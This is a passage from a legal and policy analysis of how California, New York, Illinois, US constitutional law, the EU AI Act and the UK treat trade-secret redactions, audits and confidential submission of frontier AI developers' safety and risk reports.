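Both legislatures considered having an outsider check developers' compliance but dropped this before passing their bills. An early draft of California's bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, with a summary for the attorney general (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The summary would have been exempt from public records requests.

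A New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act was more ambitious than California's approach. It would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and show the auditor unredacted material. The developer would have published the auditor's report with redactions, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have requested a version with only the redactions that federal law required.

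Senators replaced that draft on 9 June 2025, and both chambers passed the new one three days later, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* noted that the new draft no longer included the audit, in the same week that California's AI policy working group recommended third-party audits.

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept a less burdensome check on redactions by letting the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with only federally required redactions. It also required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them. The March 2026 amendment removed both provisions, leaving officials with no specific right to check redactions. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends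 the RAISE Act* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million.

Some New York lawmakers want to restore a check on developers' redactions. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would see the unredacted documents and assess whether each redaction complied with the law. The attorney general could inspect the verifier's full report, and the public would get a summary. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) showed the bill in committee with no votes by July, and a matching New York State Assembly bill (2026) went to committee in late July.

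### Illinois's audit law

Illinois went further than either state in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The audits start in January 2028. The law has the same redaction grounds as the California and New York laws, and the same basic exemptions for incident reports and internal-use summaries.

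The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can restrict note-taking and copying, and can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and keep them confidential. Much the same precautions help preserve a trade secret, so the audit should not endanger one if the developer uses them.

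Illinois officials, however, see less than the auditor. The statute entitles the emergency management agency and the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the audit report, even if they ask for more, although National Law Review describes the state as receiving full reports. The public also gets the redacted report, with a short summary. If an unredacted report or the auditor's notes end up in the state's files, the law exempts them from public records requests.

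The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor should check whether the redactions were necessary. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Deciding whether a paragraph about a testing method is a trade secret would be a good example of such a determination.

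### Should anyone check trade secret redactions?

The main criticism of these rules came before any of the three laws was final. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Hattingh (2025) examined draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. He found that the bills let developers redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets, with no process for verifying or contesting their claims.

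Hattingh argues that a developer may redact text that probably isn't a trade secret, since the definition is broad and courts usually settle the question only when someone sues. He adds that even honest redactions can defeat the purpose of publishing. In his example, a developer invents an efficient way of testing for danger, which rivals could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and the public would be unable to judge whether the model had been tested properly.

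He proposes that developers submit their redactions to the attorney general with reasons. The attorney general could challenge a claim after hearing from the company, and the company could suggest another way to disclose the information. Companies already have to defend secrecy claims in this way under federal rules on hazardous chemicals and some state rules on fracking. He would also forbid trade secret redactions where the public needs the information to understand catastrophic risks or how a developer manages them. He worries that unqualified trade secret protection now would strengthen developers' constitutional objections to stricter disclosure laws later.

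There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to developers. Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that there are strong reasons for the law to protect them. A developer knows better than a state lawyer which details would help a competitor, and publication ordered by mistake can't be undone. Sending every unredacted framework to the state would create another copy for someone to steal or leak. And the laws provide some deterrents, including penalties for misleading statements and protection for certain employees who report violations.

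These points are stronger objections to compulsory publication than to confidential inspection. The attorney general can read a passage without publishing it, and could read it at the company's offices if leaks were a concern. New York's first version would have allowed inspection on request, without requiring a review of every document. That seems a modest burden in return for making developers expect that someone might look, though it would work only if the attorney general had staff who understood the material.

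Hattingh's public-interest exception is harder to assess because it would limit only trade secret claims. A developer could often justify the same redaction on grounds of cybersecurity or public safety, since a detailed description of a safeguard may help attackers as well as rivals.

Checking redactions would also not solve the larger problem of vague frameworks, which omit information without any redaction to show readers that something is missing. If officials challenged redactions without also demanding more detail, some developers would probably write less. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" could therefore matter more than its redaction rule, if the state enforces it.

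### Who would see the example report?

If the developer in the example is large and operates in both states, it can keep the 60-page report in-house and use it to write what each law requires.

| Content | What the state receives in confidence | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | A summary of results that concern catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of results that concern catastrophic risk, when the developer releases the model |
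| Architecture details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident account | A short statement, if the event is a critical safety incident | At most, combined figures without names |
| Planned safeguards | Any that the internal-use summary mentions | The general approach in the framework, with possible redactions |

The results are much the same in California and New York. The developer would have to report the incident sooner in New York, the state could share the internal-use summary more widely, and the public there might get a fuller description of the safeguards. If the incident did not meet the definition, the developer would not have to report it to either state.

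The exemptions cover incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, but not everything a company attaches to them, so it would be a mistake for the developer to save time by sending officials the full report. The architecture section might then depend on the state's ordinary protection for trade secrets, which Waymo had to go to court to enforce.

From 2028, an auditor in Illinois could ask to read the whole report if that was reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies. If the auditor concluded that the developer had not followed its own framework, the published audit report would have to describe any material deviation, but the developer could redact the parts of the description that revealed its trade secrets.

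## Does the US Constitution limit forced disclosure?

The Constitution gives developers no general right to keep documents from the government, but it may restrict what the government can publish or make them publish. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can count as property. The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is using both arguments to challenge a California law on training data.

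### Monsanto's pesticide data

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and supply test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its registrations, and it guarded the data closely. In 1978 Congress let the EPA disclose much of such data to the public and consider one company's data when assessing a later applicant's product. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge blocked both practices.

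In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets where state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. To decide whether the government is taking property, courts weigh the character of its action, the economic impact, and the interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what an owner could fairly count on when it spent the money. Monsanto's expectations depended on when it had submitted each set of data to the EPA, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

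| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide statute provided | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about disclosing health and safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that the company had marked, and the agency accepted, as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health, safety and environmental data | No |

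The Trade Secrets Act already applied when Monsanto submitted the earliest data, but the court held that this criminal law did not guarantee confidentiality. It reasoned that, without an express promise, Monsanto should have realised that the government might come to favour disclosure, especially in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated public disclosure of the pre-1972 data as a taking.

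Between 1972 and 1978, federal law explicitly guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets that Monsanto submitted. Disclosing the data would destroy the competitive advantage that made them valuable as a secret, even though Monsanto could still use them. To rely on the guarantee, the company would still have to show that the data were trade secrets under Missouri law and that it had marked them as such when it submitted them.

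Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted data after 1978. It argued that Congress was making it give up property in return for a valuable right, but the court answered that a voluntary submission in exchange for the benefits of registration "can hardly be called a taking", as long as the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. In return, for ten years the EPA could not use Monsanto's data on new active ingredients to help a rival without Monsanto's permission.

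Even a successful claim would not have kept the data secret. The court overturned the order against the EPA because Monsanto could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, which allows such claims against the federal government. A developer that brings a takings claim against a federal agency can therefore mainly hope for compensation.

### What Monsanto means for AI documents

The terms in force when a company submits a document largely determine how much confidentiality it can expect. A legislature can set unfavourable terms for future submissions, but it may have to pay compensation if it breaks an earlier promise of confidentiality.

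A developer that volunteers a risk report to CAISI, the federal testing centre, without a written assurance of confidentiality is in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. It could ask a court to review a decision to release the report, but it would struggle to show that the release was a taking. A signed promise of confidentiality would bring the developer closer to Monsanto's position after 1972, though Monsanto's guarantee came from a statute.

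If California repealed its public records exemption for incident reports and published the reports it already held, a developer could argue that it had relied on the old law. Its argument would be weaker than Monsanto's, because the 1972 pesticide law prohibited disclosure, while an exemption from a records law may only remove officials' duty to disclose. The claim would also cover only the trade secrets in the reports.

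### Cigarette recipes and drug prices

Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list each brand's ingredients by relative amount. According to *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco*, the lists would become public records if health officials found a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that releasing them could reduce health risks, and if the attorney general advised that releasing them would not be an unconstitutional taking. vLex's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* notes that the companies had either kept their recipes secret or shared them only under a guarantee of confidentiality.

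The tobacco companies won in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the case, *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), explains that publication would have defeated the companies' reasonable expectations and probably caused them severe economic harm.

The Massachusetts law told companies in advance that the state might publish their ingredient lists, which under Monsanto could have led to the opposite result. But the pesticide law in Monsanto gave companies years of exclusive use of their data in return for submitting it, while Massachusetts offered little beyond permission to keep selling cigarettes. Tobacco companies had also developed many of their recipes before the Massachusetts law existed.

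The decision is an uncertain guide for other courts because the three judges disagreed about the reasoning (Holland & Knight, 2004). Judges Torruella and Lipez agreed on a three-part test but reached opposite results, and Judge Selya cast the second vote for the companies. The companies won an injunction, which was worth more to them than compensation because it kept the recipes secret.

The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar challenge to Oregon's drug pricing law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). A manufacturer must file a report if a drug costs at least $100 for a month's supply and its price has risen by 10% or more in a year. The report covers the reasons for the increase and the manufacturer's costs, revenue and profit. Oregon posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

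PhRMA, the drug makers' trade association, argued that Oregon would be taking property every time it used this public-interest exception. The state had never used it, although by PhRMA's count manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023. A trial judge ruled for PhRMA, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, finding that none of the usual factors supported a takings claim against the law as a whole. Judge Bea, who dissented on the free speech claim, agreed with the takings ruling. Oregon's trade secret laws had long included a public-interest exception, so in his view companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection.

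Both groups of companies sued before a state had published any of their secrets, but the tobacco companies were defending specific recipes, while PhRMA challenged every possible use of the Oregon exception. In its Supreme Court filing, Oregon (2026) describes the ruling narrowly, as holding that possible future disclosure does not invalidate the whole law. A manufacturer whose secrets Oregon published might therefore still have a claim.

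PhRMA (2026) reads the decision much more broadly, as denying drug makers any takings claim over their trade secrets. It has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*, 2026). The answer could affect AI developers, who might argue that their industry had few rules of its own until recently. That argument will weaken as more states pass AI laws. xAI filed a brief in the case in March, according to the docket (U.S. Supreme Court, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, 2026). In June the justices asked for the federal government's views before deciding whether to hear the case (Moreno, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*, 2026).

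### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train any generative AI system they make available to Californians. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that supports the law, the summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, how much data there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes personal information or material covered by intellectual property rights.

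Unlike SB 53, the law does not let developers redact trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, says that allowing such redactions reduces a state's exposure to takings claims but may also undercut transparency.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains, the company argued that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, compelling it to speak, and doing so through a law too vague to follow. In its motion, xAI made the vagueness argument against the law as written, and the other two against the law as it applied to xAI.

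Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction in March 2026, finding only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for early relief. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional.

xAI had not shown that it was likely to win its takings claim. The judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). A developer bringing such a claim needs to identify particular secrets and explain how a high-level summary would reveal them, probably in filings it asks the court to seal. xAI's position is also harder to defend because, as CAIDP notes, OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own summaries.

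xAI might be able to rely on *Monsanto* for its older data. California passed AB 2013 in September 2024 but applied it to systems released since January 2022, so a developer may have collected data before it could have known that it would have to describe that data. It would have a weaker claim over data it collected after the law passed.

Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that the judge saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win its free speech argument. That was not enough for an injunction, but it is more encouraging for xAI than the denial alone suggests.

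The judge found the record too undeveloped to say that xAI was likely to succeed on its vagueness argument. The objection is understandable, because two companies could reasonably disagree about how much detail belongs in a high-level summary. But a developer that calls a law too vague to follow may find it awkward to also argue that the law clearly requires it to reveal its secrets.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case when they heard it on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their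 training data?*

xAI's other suit, in Colorado, has less to do with confidentiality. It challenges a law against algorithmic discrimination that also requires some disclosures. The Justice Department joined xAI's side in April 2026, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its own complaint concerns equal protection: it argues that the law compels and authorises discrimination, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains.

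Three days after the Justice Department joined, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines until it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file it within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law or any replacement. The state agreed not to penalise violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

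### Why the free speech argument could matter more

A takings claim depends on a particular company's secrets, but a free speech ruling could also affect disclosure laws that don't require companies to reveal secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that the result will depend on which legal test the judges apply. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws pass because a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The trial judge applied intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Courts are more lenient still with laws that require companies to disclose only factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service.

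In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit treated the price reports as commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular drugs on the market, and it held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Oregon wanted to help buyers negotiate prices, and the judges thought it common sense that information about costs would help them. It also helped that the state published the reports itself and left companies free to tell customers whatever they liked. Judge Bea disagreed about requiring companies to report the reasons for price increases. He thought that making them explain their pricing strategy compelled non-commercial speech and failed strict scrutiny.

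The Ninth Circuit's ruling on two California climate laws, issued nine days before it heard xAI's appeal, shows which forced disclosures the court may allow. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it blocked requirements to report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains and to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks and how they are responding.

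A training data summary is closer to the emissions figures, since it mostly describes what a company has done. The safety frameworks and risk summaries that developers must publish under SB 53 look more like the climate-risk reports, because they require predictions and judgements about danger. The comparison is imperfect, because a state has a stronger reason to demand information about a product that might kill people than about a company's exposure to climate change. Still, SB 53 could fail a free speech challenge even if xAI loses its challenge to AB 2013.

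### Is confidential submission safer for the state?

A state faces less constitutional risk if it collects documents in confidence than if it publishes them or makes developers publish them. If a regulator keeps a document confidential, the developer keeps its advantage over rivals, so in most cases it would have lost too little to support a takings claim.

A regulator's use of a document could be a taking even if the document stays confidential. In Monsanto, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the EPA's internal use of data to assess a competitor's application could be a taking if it broke the statutory guarantee. A developer could make a similar argument if a regulator promised to use its unpublished safeguards only to assess that developer, then used them to help a rival comply.

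A reporting requirement may violate the First Amendment even if the state keeps the reports confidential. A California law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and give them to the attorney general on request, but exempted the reports from public disclosure. In NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to form and express opinions about content that might harm children. An AI developer could cite that case to challenge the requirement that it send California summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The state could answer that those summaries concern physical danger and crime, and do not require the developer to judge whether lawful content is harmful.

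If a new state law ordered the developer to publish the entire example report, the developer's strongest takings claim would be over the architecture details. Its claims over the test scores and planned safeguards would be weaker, and it would have almost no claim over the incident account. It could make a free speech argument about all 60 pages, but that argument would be strongest where the report gives the developer's opinion of its own safeguards.

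If the law instead ordered the developer to give the existing report to a regulator in confidence, the developer would lose most of its takings claim. Its free speech argument would also be weaker, because it wrote the report for its own purposes and the state would not be forcing it to form new opinions.

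## How do the EU and the UK protect submitted documents?

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials who receive a risk report, and any experts they appoint, must keep its confidential information secret. But the developer can't refuse to give them what they ask for. Europeans can also request a copy under a separate law, which makes the developer explain what harm disclosure would do. Britain's AI Security Institute receives only what companies agree to give it, and an exemption for information given in confidence protects much of that from public requests.

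### What a developer must send to Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Article 53 of the AI Act requires their makers to keep technical documentation, including the architecture, training process and test results, and to give it to the office on request. Article 55 adds duties for makers of models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. They must test the models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* says the figure is under review.

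Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Mondaq, *The AI Act Code Of Practice*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not adhere to the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*).

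The safety and security chapter requires a signatory to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The company can have up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the office accepts that it is acting in good faith. A Model Report describes the model's architecture in general terms, gives test results with sample inputs and outputs, and explains the safeguards and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must also include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as its confidentiality obligations allow.

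The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy unless a national security law requires redaction. This is the biggest difference from California and New York, where the developer can keep the example report in-house and send officials a short summary. The EU would require the developer to submit most of what the example report contains. It could leave out the finer details of the architecture, although the AI Office could request those under Article 53.

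The Code also gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. California and New York law would not require a report in that case.

The public gets much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary of each Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", a broader category than trade secrets. A developer could probably cut more from its European summary than California's redaction rule allows. But the AI Office holds the full text and can see what the company removed, whereas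 California's attorney general has no express right to see redacted material.

### What the AI Office can demand

Until August 2026, the Commission had to ask developers for access to their models, much as Britain does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May, OpenAI offered the Commission its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings with Anthropic. The British institute had already tested Mythos.

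On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 91*, which sets out the power to demand documents, says a model's maker "shall supply the information requested". The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, but the article contains no exception for trade secrets. The maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering misleadingly is €15 million or 3% of global turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

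Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model itself if the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows access to extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

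The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, dates them to the 24th. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The Commission has not named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

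Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". The Act lets companies decline simple requests about some AI systems, but Article 91 has no such option for models. A developer that treated the request as optional because of its title could face a fine. Both accounts describe only written questions, although the July rules permit access to weights.

### The confidentiality duty and its exceptions

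Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and "confidential business information", including source code. The inclusion of confidential business information helps protect material like the incident account, which may be confidential without being a trade secret. Article 53(7), in the version published by Mishcon de Reya, applies the duty to all documentation that authorities obtain under Article 53.

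Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties require officials to keep professional secrets after they leave office. Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission accept the same obligations. Under the July rules, the Commission must consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and may dismiss an expert who fails to maintain those arrangements.

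The confidentiality duty in Article 78 has several exceptions. It does not cover disclosures that the Trade Secrets Directive protects, such as revealing misconduct to protect the general public interest. It also doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information with one another or warning the public of a danger, or override duties to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Article 78 does not require anyone to get the developer's consent for these disclosures or to notify the developer.

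The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text on EUR-Lex leaves Articles 53, 55, 78, 91 and 92 unchanged, so the confidentiality terms for models stay the same. But the amendments give the AI Office a second way to obtain documents. The Office now supervises most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For those systems, it can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. It must publish its decisions with the company's name, while taking account of the company's interest in protecting confidential information.

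### When a rival's lawyers read the report

If the Commission considers fining a competitor and the example report is part of its evidence, the competitor has a right to see the evidence so that it can defend itself. The July rules are meant to respect this right while protecting the developer's secrets, so they treat the competitor and its outside advisers differently.

The competitor itself receives the documents that the Commission cites in its preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, after signing terms that forbid them to tell their client what it contains. Any of them who goes to work for the competitor, or for another company in the same market, within three years of the investigation must inform the Commission and give assurances about the material they have read.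 An engineer who kept to these terms could still be influenced by a design they had studied. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the advisers too, if the harm to the company that supplied it would outweigh the document's importance to the defence.

The Commission can give the developer a deadline to justify each secrecy claim, supply a redacted version and describe what it removed. If the developer misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if it finds an "overriding interest" in doing so. It must first warn the developer, which then has one week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

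These rules slightly disadvantage companies that volunteer documents. If a developer voluntarily gives the Commission a document in such a case, the rules treat the developer as having agreed that the competitor's side may have access. The rules don't assume this agreement if the developer waits for a formal demand, although the Commission can still give the competitor's advisers access to the file.

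The rules apply to fining proceedings over AI models. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a draft published on 12 October 2026 would make similar arrangements for AI systems and allow access to the full file only through outside advisers. The Commission took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Can a journalist ask the Commission for a copy?

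Regulation 1049/2001 is the EU's counterpart to FOIA. It gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right of access to documents held by the EU's institutions, including documents companies sent them. Applicants don't have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to reply, and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the applicant can ask it to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

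The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The same rule applies if disclosure would undermine the purpose of inspections or investigations. A separate exception for public security applies regardless of the public interest in disclosure, and it might cover a detailed description of a safeguard that attackers could exploit. If only part of a document qualifies for an exception, the Commission must release the rest. It must consult the company before deciding whether to release the company's document, unless the decision is clear, but the company cannot veto the release.

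Article 78 requires authorities to respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes Regulation 1049/2001. EU courts usually try to apply two such laws together instead of letting one cancel the other. They would probably treat Article 78 as a reason to take a developer's secrecy claim seriously, but reject an argument that it exempts every document the AI Office receives from release.

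Two cases about the European Medicines Agency show how much harm a company has to prove. In PTC Therapeutics International v. EMA (2020), another drug company had asked the agency for a clinical trial report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. PTC wanted the agency to withhold the entire report because it could help a competitor win approval for a rival drug. The agency removed some details, including batch numbers, and decided to release the rest. In MSD Animal Health Innovation v. EMA (2020), the makers of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs, tried to stop the agency from releasing toxicology reports.

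The Court of Justice ruled for the agency in both cases. A company must explain how releasing the information would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable. PTC had made a general claim about the whole report without showing the agency which passages would cause the harm. The court also held that an institution may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality in some circumstances but never has to, rejecting its legal adviser's recommendation to presume that such reports were confidential.

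The developer should therefore treat the Commission's consultation as its main chance to argue against disclosure. It should identify the passages in the example report that a rival could use and explain how, much as it would under FOIA. But American courts no longer require proof of competitive harm, so stating that the information has always been kept private helps a developer much more in the US than in the EU.

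The Commission could defend a refusal more easily once it had opened a case. EU courts have accepted general presumptions of confidentiality for the Commission's merger and cartel files, partly because outsiders could otherwise get around the rules on who may see the evidence. Fining proceedings under the AI Act now have similar rules, so the Commission could claim the same presumption for those files. It would be harder to claim for a Model Report that a company filed routinely, which is more like the drug companies' reports.

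The applicant can still win by showing an overriding public interest, but must explain why the public needs this particular information, since a general appeal to transparency is rarely enough. Legislation can make this easier. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. In two 2019 cases, the General Court held that toxicity and cancer studies of glyphosate, a weedkiller, concerned such emissions, and it annulled decisions by the EU's food safety authority to withhold parts of them. No equivalent presumption covers information about dangerous AI models, so a journalist seeking the incident account would have to show that the public interest in it is overriding.

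### Who should decide whether something is secret?

A developer is usually the first to claim that information is secret, and the outcome often depends on whether anyone checks that claim. The EU Court of Justice considered such checks in CK v. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy.

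The court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied. If the firm believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court. That body would weigh the competing interests and decide how much the customer could see. A member state could not decide this in advance with a rule that normally put trade secrets first.

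In *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Oxford Business Law Blog, July 2025), Gauci argues that the AI Act falls short of this standard. He reads Article 78 as favouring companies because regulators must show that disclosure is strictly necessary, while a company can obstruct them merely by claiming confidentiality. He proposes a presumption in favour of disclosure and a 30-day limit for companies to justify their claims. If a company failed to justify a claim in time, regulators would automatically see the material in a secure setting.

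Part of this argument rests on a misreading of Article 78. The words "strictly necessary" limit what authorities may request, not what they may disclose. Gauci also quotes the article as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the article does not contain that phrase. More importantly, Article 78 governs how officials treat documents they have obtained and gives developers no right to withhold documents. A developer that refused an Article 91 request on trade secret grounds would risk a fine.

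Gauci has a stronger case when he says that the Act has no procedure for resolving disputed secrecy claims. The July 2026 rules add one, with deadlines and a penalty for failing to justify a claim, but it applies only once the Commission has opened fining proceedings. If a developer files a Model Report in the ordinary way and marks every page secret, it may never have to justify the marking unless someone requests the document.

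Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, read the same provisions as more favourable to openness. They note that under Article 53, regulators already receive the most information, in confidence; businesses that build on the model receive what they need; and the public receives a summary of the training data. In their view, Article 78 does not make secrecy absolute, because it incorporates the exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, which allows disclosure that EU law requires.

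One paper proposes that a developer should have to prove its secrecy claims and that an authority should decide them, recording reasons that a court can review. Information that people need to enforce their rights would be presumed open. The paper focuses mainly on the training data summary, which copyright owners need to find out whether a developer used their work. It criticises the Commission's template for this summary for leaving developers too many choices about disclosure.

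The proposal would be harder to apply to a risk report. The customer in Dun & Bradstreet had a personal right to an explanation, and the court only had to decide how trade secrecy limited that right. Nobody has a comparable right to read about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, so the ruling alone can't force a developer to publish more of the example report.

As a procedure, though, the proposal fits risk reports rather well. The AI Office already has the complete Model Report and can compare it with the public summary, so it could ask the developer to justify the removals without collecting any more confidential information. The Code doesn't give the office a process for overruling a removal, but a developer that cut far more than the Code allows would struggle to show that it was complying. The main burden would be staff time, since deciding whether a paragraph about a safeguard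 is commercially sensitive requires someone who understands both the safeguard and the market.

### Britain's voluntary system

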